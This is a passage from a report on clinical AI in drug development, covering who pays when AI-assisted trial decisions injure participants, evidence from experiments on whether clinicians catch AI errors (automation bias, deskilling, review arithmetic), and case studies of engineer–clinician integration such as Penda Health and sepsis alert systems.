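The company that compensates the teacher may not bear the final cost. Hospitals often ask sponsors to indemnify them, which means covering the hospital's losses from claims. According to *Spotlight on compliance who pays when trial subjects are injured*, some US institutions insist that commercial sponsors cover both the institution and the patients. Others have told participants to expect neither money nor free care.

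An indemnity often excludes injuries caused by the hospital's negligence or by departures from the protocol. Suppose the protocol requires the investigator to record a judgement before looking at the model's label, but the investigator is too busy and looks at the label first. The sponsor might then refuse to cover the hospital, and a rule meant to make the review more independent would have shifted the cost to the hospital. A hospital should therefore check that its staff have time for the review before it signs the agreement.

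The sponsor's contract with the supplier also affects who pays. If the teacher wins $4 million from the sponsor and the software licence limits the supplier's liability to $250,000, the sponsor may have to bear the other $3.75 million even if the model was entirely to blame. The supplier would then have little financial reason to fix rare faults. Under the EU directive, companies can't use such a clause to reduce what they owe the injured person, but they can still divide the cost among themselves by contract.

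Reed Smith advises companies to specify who is responsible for safety updates, secure access to the information they would need to defend a claim, and check that their insurance covers software. Software coverage is easy to overlook in a trial. The sponsor's policy may cover the drug, the investigator's may cover medical mistakes, and the supplier's may cover software failures, so the three insurers could spend years disputing which of these caused the teacher's injury.

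### Does the physician take too much of the blame?

The investigator signed the approval but didn't choose the training data, set the cut-off or decide how many records to review in a day. Critics argue that physicians in this position are blamed for faults they could not see. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash. The system's makers and buyers are protected, so they have less reason to improve it.

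Some clinicians expect to be held responsible when AI-assisted decisions harm patients. Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, interviewed 11 physicians, five nurses, three pharmacists and three allied health professionals. A psychiatrist expected to be liable for following bad AI advice as "the clinician of record", but couldn't say whether the hospital or the software company would be liable too. A cardiologist worried about being questioned for overruling the AI when it was right and being held responsible for the outcome when it was wrong. An intensive care nurse said that nurses "carry risk but not authority". Many participants said they would follow conventional practice, whatever the AI recommended, until the rules were clearer.

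These interviews are evidence of what clinicians fear, but not of how courts treat clinicians. The researchers selected people who already knew something about digital tools, and some participants were imagining future uses of AI. The interviews covered three of Jordan's twelve governorates. They concerned ordinary care, so they are only indirect evidence about drug trials.

A randomised study in NEJM AI (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on part of the cardiologist's worry. In it, 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Some read that an AI had also missed it, and others that an AI had found it.

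| What the mock jurors read | Held the radiologist liable for the brain bleed | Held the radiologist liable for the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

When the mock jurors in the brain-bleed case also learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the 72.9% fell to 48.8%. A hospital that keeps good records of its model's error rates could therefore help protect its physicians.

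In a follow-up experiment, the AI again flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who had looked at the scan once, after the AI flagged it, but only 53% blamed one who had looked twice. The second look did not help the patient, since the radiologist still missed the bleed. The jurors seem to have given credit for visible effort. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second reading would also reduce blame when the AI misses the problem, as it did in the teacher's case.

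The closest comparison is the condition in which the AI also missed the problem, because the model and the investigator agreed about the patient. The results suggest that jurors might have judged the investigator more harshly for sending her home against the model's advice. That gives physicians a reason to follow a "high risk" label but less reason to question a "low risk" one, and in this trial the dangerous errors are wrong "low risk" labels. The evidence is indirect because it comes from radiology. The participants also read short descriptions, whereas real jurors hear from lawyers and witnesses and discuss the case with one another.

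### One person to answer, or several

There is a serious argument for keeping one person answerable. The teacher has met the investigator but may not know the supplier exists. If she has to sue four parties, each can blame the other three, and her costs go up. A physician who expects to answer personally also has a reason to open the record before approving a label.

This is a good argument for giving patients one clear party to claim against, but it doesn't show that the party should be a physician. If the teacher needs $4 million and the investigator's insurance covers $1 million, a claim against the investigator leaves her $3 million short. The sponsor is a better choice because it chose to use the model, should have the test results, and can buy insurance for the whole trial. The investigator would still answer to their professional body for a careless approval.

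Several of Abu Assab and colleagues' interviewees wanted developers, institutions and clinicians to have clearly defined shares of responsibility, with legal protection for clinicians who rely in good faith on a validated tool. That protection would need limits so that it doesn't cover physicians who approve everything without reading it. Agyei proposes assigning responsibilities at every stage of a clinical AI system's life and specifying who investigates incidents and how patients are told and compensated. The proposal doesn't describe existing law.

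A reasonable principle is that each party should pay for what it could have known about and prevented. In the teacher's case, this would depend on what went wrong:

| What went wrong | Who should bear most of the cost |
|---|---|
| The hospital's laboratory changed its units and told nobody | The hospital |
| The supplier changed the cut-off in an update without notice | The supplier |
| The sponsor knew that the model had barely been tested on people like her | The sponsor |
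| Her record mentioned a bad reaction to a similar drug, and the investigator had time to read it but didn't | The investigator, or the hospital as employer |
| The investigator had two minutes for each record | Whoever set the workload |

To apply this principle, investigators must be able to reconstruct what happened. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic system that records the probability it gives to each option at every step. A reviewer can remove one test result, run the case again and see whether the decision changes. The researchers tested the system on the records of 546 emergency admissions, and in the four cases where it was confident but wrong, they traced each decision to a single imaging report. This is indirect evidence from emergency care, but a similar log for Drug A could show whether a wrong laboratory value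 led to the teacher's label, though not who should have noticed the value. The companies may take years to settle that question, and the sponsor should pay for her care in the meantime.

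## Do human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

A sponsor that has a physician approve a model's labels assumes the physician will notice the wrong ones. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving clinicians AI advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. Nearly all of these experiments concern ordinary care, such as reading scans or diagnosing patients, so they are indirect evidence about drug development.

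### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong. It can lead a reviewer to follow a wrong suggestion, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Researchers first described the bias in aviation, but it is also common in medicine. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false finding of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Some patients then got drugs they didn't need.

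Reviewers miss mistakes partly because the AI has a good track record. If a system has been right 200 times in a row, a reviewer who checks the next output closely will probably find no error, so it seems reasonable to check less. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues built up this trust deliberately. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

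Experience helped, but even the best group followed bad advice or made some other mistake more than half the time. The researchers made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient depended on the ratings. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

Time pressure is another cause, because accepting an answer is quicker than checking it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify. An investigator with two minutes can compare a creatinine value with the laboratory report, but can't check a risk score based on 400 variables.

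The order in which people see information also affects their judgment. A physician who first reads "pneumonia" may look for signs of pneumonia and give less weight to signs of a blood clot in the lung. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it can happen without AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when it supposedly came from a human expert as when it came from an AI, so telling staff to distrust computers won't solve the whole problem.

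The absence of a warning can also mislead people. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% alone but only 39% with the AI. The study was small and included an unusually high number of AI errors. But the result is worrying for drug safety, where a model may label thousands of reports non-serious and a reviewer may take the lack of a flag as reassurance.

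### Experiments with language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

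Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These scores cover all six cases, but the advice contained errors in only three. If those errors didn't affect the other three cases, they lowered the physicians' scores by about 28 points on the cases where the advice was wrong. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some may have avoided the errors by not reading the advice. The trial can't show whether the 20-hour training course helped, because everyone had taken it, but it does show that errors can still mislead physicians who have had this training.

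However, reviewers sometimes agree with a wrong AI for reasons other than automation bias. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors in Spain hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to some of the consultations and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it.

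When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time. In the other consultations, the assistant ran in the background, and doctors who couldn't see its wrong suggestions gave the same diagnosis 39% of the time. The difference could be due to chance. The 39% shows how often the same symptoms misled both the doctor and the AI. An investigator reviewing the Drug A model faces the same difficulty when a high-risk participant has normal laboratory values. The company that makes the assistant was involved in the study, which used deliberately difficult cases.

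Clinicians can also trust an AI too little. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, June 2026) reported a test of GPT-5 with 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists. One group diagnosed difficult written cases alone. The other recorded its own answers, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise.

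One group of clinicians raised its accuracy from 25% to 57.5% after seeing GPT-5's suggestions, compared with 37% for the clinicians who worked alone. GPT-5 by itself scored 77%. In 178 cases, the clinician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The clinicians switched to a correct answer in 85 of these cases and kept a wrong one in 93.

Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after the clinician saw a wrong suggestion. This is encouraging, but the 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 agreed with the clinician, so the clinicians resisted bad advice fewer than 68 times. The two trials also can't be compared directly, because Qazi and colleagues planted persuasive errors, while Bentegeac and colleagues used whatever mistakes GPT-5 made.

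### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. That shortfall averaged 0.23 in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of results.

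The outcome depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, an AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong, while people who are worse than the AI often overrule it when they shouldn't.

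*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only the studies from 2022 and 2023, but newer work suggests that the problem persists. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. If the results follow a bell curve, a loss of 0.35 means that the better one working alone would beat the combination about 60% of the time.

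In the 2026 analysis, the authors checked only small samples of the agents' work, and the studies differed greatly in their tasks and measures of success. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which suggests a better way to organise the work, but these studies may also have differed in other ways.

### When review reduces errors

A reviewer can lower the quality of an AI's output by changing outputs that were already right. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and 20 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors fixes 14 and misses 6. If the reviewer also wrongly overturns 3% of the 980 correct outputs, that adds about 29 errors, for a total of about 35, compared with 20 without review. If the reviewer wrongly overturns only 1%, that adds about 10 errors, for a total of about 16.

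Review therefore reduces the number of errors only when the reviewer fixes more than they introduce:

share of errors caught × share of outputs that are wrong > share of correct outputs overturned × share of outputs that are correct

The table shows how this limit changes with the quality of the model, for a reviewer who always catches 70% of the errors.

| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Errors the reviewer fixes | Share of correct outputs the reviewer can overturn before review does net harm |
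|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 7.8% |
| 20 | 14 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 0.35% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.07% |

A reviewer who improves a mediocre model can make an excellent one worse. If a supplier's update cuts the error rate from 10% to 0.5%, a reviewer who overturns 1% of correct outputs goes from reducing errors to adding them, without changing how they work. A company should therefore reconsider its review process when the model gets much better, as well as when it gets worse.

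The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which is often wrong in medicine. In the earlier example of Drug A, the model labelled 700 participants low risk, and 8 of them would have the dangerous reaction. Suppose a physician catches two of the eight but also keeps 3% of the other 692, or about 21 people, in hospital unnecessarily. The number of wrong decisions rises from 8 to 27, but the sponsor should accept 21 unnecessary nights in hospital so that two people get treatment in time. The sponsor can account for this by multiplying each side of the formula by the harm that one error of that kind causes.

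For other tasks, counting every error equally is about right. If a model measures tumours to determine a trial's main result, a reviewer's wrong correction distorts the result as much as the model's wrong measurement does.

A company can also have a second reviewer settle any disagreement between the first reviewer and the model. In the original example, the first reviewer disagrees with the model about 43 times, rightly in 14 cases and wrongly in 29. If the second reviewer is right in 90% of these cases, about 10 errors remain instead of 35. The second reviewer checks only about 43 of the 1,000 outputs, so they can't catch the six errors that the first reviewer missed. The AIM-NASH workflow for liver biopsies does something similar, but only when the pathologist and the tool differ by at least two points.

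The formula also assumes that a reviewer who notices an error knows the right answer. A safety officer may see that a date in a report must be wrong without being able to find the correct one.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that AI can help clinicians in real care comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the MASAI trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, software first rated each mammogram's risk of cancer. One radiologist then read those with a low or intermediate risk, and two read those with a high risk. The radiologists also used the software to help detect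 suspicious findings.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, and it did. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

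That saving comes almost entirely from how the trial divided the work. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of mammograms went to one radiologist instead of two. For 10,000 women, standard screening takes 20,000 readings. With AI, 9,000 women need one reading and 1,000 need two, for a total of 11,000, or 45% fewer.

A radiologist still read every mammogram and decided whether the woman needed more tests, rather than approving a finished diagnosis. The AI's score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. If the software gave a cancer a low score, one radiologist could still find it, which is much safer than a trial-screening model that removes a patient from a list nobody checks. The software also directed second readings to the mammograms most likely to show cancer, so fewer went to healthy women.

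Sánchez suggests another reason for the good results. A radiologist can quickly check a spot that software has marked on an image, but checking a language model's complete diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making the diagnosis. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly in these trials.

The trial showed that AI improved on two radiologists, but it had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it could not show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. Some of the extra cancers might have surfaced later, and others might never have harmed the women. The researchers did not measure deaths or how many women had treatment they didn't need.

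A drug company could copy this arrangement for side-effect reports. One safety physician would read every report, and a model would choose which ones a second physician should also read. This would save less time than letting the model close reports by itself, but if a wrong score kept a report from the second physician, the first would still have read it.

### Can reviewers lose their skill?

Reviewers may catch fewer errors over time if the AI does work that used to keep them in practice. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those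 they performed without it in the three months after.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. This is a large drop. If it held for 10,000 patients, doctors would find adenomas in about 600 fewer of them.

However, this study was observational, meaning the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Something else may have changed at the same time. For example, if the later patients were younger, fewer of them would have had adenomas. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for the differences they had recorded, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded ones. Sánchez names seasonal variation and general trends over time as other possible explanations. With only three months of follow-up, the study also can't show whether any loss of skill lasts.

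Omer Ahmad, a University College London doctor quoted by Scimex who was not involved in the study, called it "the first real-world clinical evidence" of such deskilling. The finding is a good reason to investigate further, but a single study like this can't establish the cause. A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for a year and others to work without it, then compare how well both groups perform without AI.

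Companies don't need to wait for that test. A safety physician who normally reviews a model's judgements could assess 20 reports a month without the model. This would keep the physician in practice and show whether their accuracy was falling. Sánchez also proposes regular checks of unassisted skill, but acknowledges that nobody has yet shown they work.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If seeing the AI's answer first causes anchoring, having reviewers record their own judgement beforehand might prevent it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested this with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis first, and others gave their own answers first. In both groups the system then listed where the physician's and the AI's opinions agreed and disagreed, and criticised each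 diagnosis.

Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's answer first, 82% when they answered first, and 75% when they used only conventional resources. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first, which is the opposite of the effect expected from anchoring on the AI's answer.

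Despite this result, it could still be useful for physicians to judge a case before seeing the AI's answer. The AI alone scored about 90%, so physicians who were strongly influenced by it would usually benefit. Judging first should help most when the AI is wrong, but the trial did not plant errors to test this. The arrangement with the best average score might also be the worst at catching rare mistakes. A trial that planted errors and compared both orders could settle the question.

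Everett and colleagues also found that the AI could anchor on the physician's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI went first, but 48% of the time when it had been given the physician's answer. The technical team can prevent this by withholding the physician's answer until the model has finished. Otherwise the physician may mistake a repetition of their own opinion for confirmation.

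*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results. Any case the AI scored above a set level went to a joint discussion, even if no radiologist had found anything suspicious. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and called back 4% fewer women for more tests.

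Judging first also takes time. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who followed the instructions took about 92 seconds longer per case when they answered first. At that rate, reviewing the 700 low-risk labels in the Drug A example would take about 18 hours longer. That is a modest amount of time when a missed error could kill someone, but it would be hard to justify for correcting routine dates.

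### Explanations and warnings

The evidence is mixed on the common expectation that reviewers will catch more errors if the AI explains its reasoning. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in their 2024 analysis, but in their 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. The change may be due to better explanations from newer models or to other differences between the studies.

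In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) show that the form of an AI's explanation affects how accurately radiologists diagnose cases. They randomly divided 101 US radiologists into four groups, each of which diagnosed 20 cases. One group had no AI. The other three saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The radiologists who saw the argument were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The other two formats produced smaller gains that could be due to chance.

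However, the step-by-step argument did not help radiologists much in rejecting wrong answers. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, 30% of those who saw the argument accepted the diagnosis, compared with 31% of those who saw only a diagnosis. The argument's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from cases where the AI was right. Radiologists who saw the list did much worse, with 80% giving the AI's wrong first choice. A list may look like a careful survey of the possibilities, so people stop looking for others.

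Warnings may help reviewers catch more errors than explanations do. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic light for each case. The light's colour depended on the average of three accuracy ratings of the recommendation, each from a model in a different family. The physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't.

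The result is promising because the intervention addresses the actual problem, that reviewers don't know where to look. But the true effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points, and the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. The light would also stay green if all three models made the same mistake, and reviewers might then check even less. A company that uses such a light should measure how many errors it marks green.

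### Planted errors and named reviewers

Companies can test how well their reviewers catch mistakes by planting known errors in ordinary work. Brice Dreamer, a consultant O'Connell interviewed for *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape* (2026), advises managers to pay attention when the rate of corrections drops to zero or reviews suddenly become faster. Either change could mean that the AI has improved or that people have stopped checking. If reviewers still catch the planted errors, the AI has probably improved.

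Planted errors can also make reviewers more alert, since they know there is something to find. But the trials above used them to measure performance over a few cases, and did not test whether they keep people alert for months. Planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who catches every absurd creatinine value may still miss a problem with a participant whose values look normal. Somebody then has to remove every planted error, so that a fictional death doesn't end up in a real safety database.

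A company needs a large test to apply the formula above. If a reviewer catches 35 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 82%. If the same reviewer wrongly overturns 10 of 1,000 correct outputs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With 20 errors per 1,000 outputs, the limit on wrong overturns for a reviewer who catches 70% of errors is 1.4%, which falls within that range, so even this test can't show whether the review helps. Companies therefore need to combine results over months or across several reviewers who do the same task.

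Drapeau proposes qualifying a named person for one system, version and task, which would give these tests a formal role. General awareness of AI risks would not be enough to pass, which is consistent with what happened to the trained physicians in Pakistan. Drapeau also wants the company to show first that the model can do the task. Good performance at finding and summarising old deviation reports does not show that a model can identify the cause of a new one, and no reviewer can make up for using it that way.

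No trial has yet compared qualified reviewers with ordinary ones. Reviewers also know they are being watched during a qualification test, and one who does well may still skim when busy. Unannounced planted errors would show how the same reviewer performs on an ordinary day.

### How far these results apply to drug development

None of the experiments in this section involved people reviewing AI in drug development. The closest match to the tasks they tested is probably the work of a safety physician who judges whether a drug caused a reaction, because this resembles diagnosis and often relies on a written case. An investigator who approves a patient for a trial does similar work, but can compare the model's answer with fixed criteria. A quality specialist who reviews an AI-written procedure does something quite different, and the results are little help in estimating how many missing steps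 that person would notice.

Wrong advice misleads both radiologists reading images and physicians diagnosing written cases. It probably misleads experts in drug development too, since there is no obvious reason why the same people would resist it when they work for a drug company.

The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. In the two trials by Qazi and colleagues, half of the cases that participants saw with flawed advice contained an error, while a drug company's model might be wrong once in 500 outputs. It is harder to stay alert for rare errors, so real reviewers might do worse. But they may also have more time, know that an inspector could question their work, and have a colleague who checks the output again. A company can't calculate from the published trials which of these effects is larger in its own case.

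The experiments also had known right answers, which drug development often lacks. Two experienced safety physicians can disagree about whether a drug caused a rash, and nobody may ever find out who was right. A company can measure whether a reviewer spots an invented drug name, but "wrongly overturned" has no clear meaning when the correct answer is a matter of opinion. For those judgements, the company could compare the reviewer with a panel of physicians who haven't seen the AI's answer.

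The mammography trial has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It involved real patients, and follow-up revealed many missed cancers, but it tested one AI system on one task in one country's screening programme. A drug company usually doesn't have 100,000 similar cases, or a later event that shows which ones it got wrong. It can divide the work as the trial did, but it will have to run its own tests to find out whether it gets the same benefit.

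## Does closer integration improve accountability and safety?

Closer integration means that technical teams and clinical decision-makers work in joint teams instead of through handovers. The main argument for it is that a reviewer often misses an error that somebody else in the organisation could have explained. In their joint principles, EMA and the FDA expect companies to integrate both kinds of expertise, but they cite no comparison of integrated and separate teams. It is unclear whether anyone has made that comparison in drug development. The nearest evidence is indirect because it comes from ordinary care, and most of it compares using a tool with using no tool rather than comparing ways of working.

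### Five claims in one

The idea that integration makes AI safer combines several claims, and a team could do well on one and badly on another.

| Claim | What would show it | What people could mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| The team defines the problem better | Fewer models need a redesign after launch | A physician attended the planning meetings |
| Staff find faults sooner | Less time between a fault's appearance and its discovery | More fault reports, which may only mean more faults |
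| Clinicians make more use of correct advice | They follow right answers more often and wrong ones no more often | They follow the AI more often |
| Responsibility is clearer | Staff asked separately name the same person | A document names someone |
| Fewer patients come to harm | Fewer deaths, injuries or failed treatments | Better medical records |

The last claim matters most and is the hardest to test. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) found that researchers had tested only three of the devices on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. Without such tests for the other devices, researchers cannot tell whether devices help patients more when engineers and physicians build them together.

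### Penda Health before and after active support

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, is the most informative case because it studied one tool before and after a deliberate effort to work more closely with the clinicians using it. The tool, AI Consult, runs in the background while a clinician writes up a visit. A language model checks each part of the record and shows green for no concern, yellow for advice or red for a serious problem. The clinician must acknowledge a red warning but can leave the decision unchanged.

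Penda's clinical and IT staff designed the tool together, which changed its design. They first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. In testing, they learned that the clinician had usually explained the next steps to the patient by then and found it awkward to take them back, so they moved the check to when the clinician finishes a section of the record. An engineer working only from patient records would have struggled to discover this problem.

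*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool in 39,849 visits. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each clinic. Independent physicians who didn't know which visits involved the tool looked for errors in the records of 5,666 visits.

For the first month, from 30 January 2025, clinicians had training but little encouragement to use the tool. From 1 March to 18 April, respected colleagues in each clinic coached them, and Penda told each clinician how they ranked at resolving red warnings. The table shows how many fewer errors clinicians with the tool made than those without it.

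| Type of error | First month | With active support |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% fewer | 31.8% fewer |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% fewer | 10.3% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% fewer | 16.0% fewer |
| Treatment | 4.3% fewer | 12.7% fewer |

Clinicians with the tool also left fewer red warnings unresolved. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red warning (the software ran silently for clinicians without access). The share later fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

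These results are consistent with integration helping, but Penda also repaired the software between the two periods. Staff who sat with clinicians at every clinic during the first month noticed that advice often arrived too late because the system was handling so many requests at once. Engineers rewrote the code to bring the average response time below three seconds, and the team changed when warnings appeared. The later improvement could therefore have come from the coaching, the faster software, the new timing of warnings or a month's practice.

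Testing before launch had missed the delay, so finding it is some evidence that working closely together reveals faults. But an automatic log of response times might have revealed it on the first day, without any clinic visits. The visits were probably more valuable for a problem that no software log would explain. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so the advice came too late however fast the software was.

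The improvement between the two periods is also less certain than the table suggests. A rough calculation from the published margins of error shows that chance could explain the improvements in diagnosis and treatment. The improvement in history-taking is only just statistically significant.

Penda's ranking may also have encouraged clinicians to clear red warnings without questioning them, because it rewarded them whether or not the warnings were right. By the end, at least a tenth of the clinicians with the tool left no red warnings unresolved. An expert panel later reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. A clinician who clears every warning will eventually follow such advice. A drug company that copies Penda's coaching should also measure how often its staff rightly reject the AI's advice.

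OpenAI, which makes the language model, paid for the study and helped to analyse and report it.

### The trial that followed

The expert panel's review was part of a larger trial that measured what happened to patients. The trial (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) began enrolling patients four days after the earlier study ended. It randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinicians to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days.

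Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the true effect could be anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. For example, one clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other.

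Clinicians who had the tool were more likely to write down an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) describes this as better decision-making, but the experts were judging written records. The trial found no clear difference in how clinicians prescribed antibiotics or treated high blood pressure, so some may have written better notes without treating patients differently.

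Clinicians fully followed the advice behind only 195 of the 1,000 red warnings, partly followed it in 573 cases and ignored it in 232. The panel considered most of the advice sound and thought the clinicians' choice was unjustified in 716 cases. Penda had by then spent months working with its clinicians on this problem. Some of those in the trial may have been new to the tool, but the result suggests that good cooperation between engineers and clinicians doesn't guarantee that clinicians will use good advice.

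The trial can't show what the cooperation itself achieved, because every clinician in it worked for Penda and it compared those who had the tool with those who didn't. Some clinicians in the group without the tool may also have used it in the earlier study and kept the habits they learned, which would make the tool look less useful than it is.

### Two sepsis warning systems

Older evidence comes from software that warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed a system called TREWS with continuing advice from nurses and intensive care doctors. The software company Epic released another in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* compares the two and considers the clinicians' part in designing TREWS a major reason for its better results.

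Clinicians influenced the system's design. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes how, after their feedback, the version at one hospital waited for a sign of organ damage before warning anyone. This would tend to reduce false alarms but could delay some warnings, and clinicians are well placed to judge whether that trade-off is worthwhile. Staff at five hospitals recorded a judgement on 89% of the system's 31,591 alerts, while staff at one health system that used Epic's model acknowledged only 13% of alerts in 2023.

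Patients also did better when staff responded quickly to TREWS. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis, in which the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed an alert within three hours. If the quick response caused the whole difference, it would save 33 lives per 1,000 such patients.

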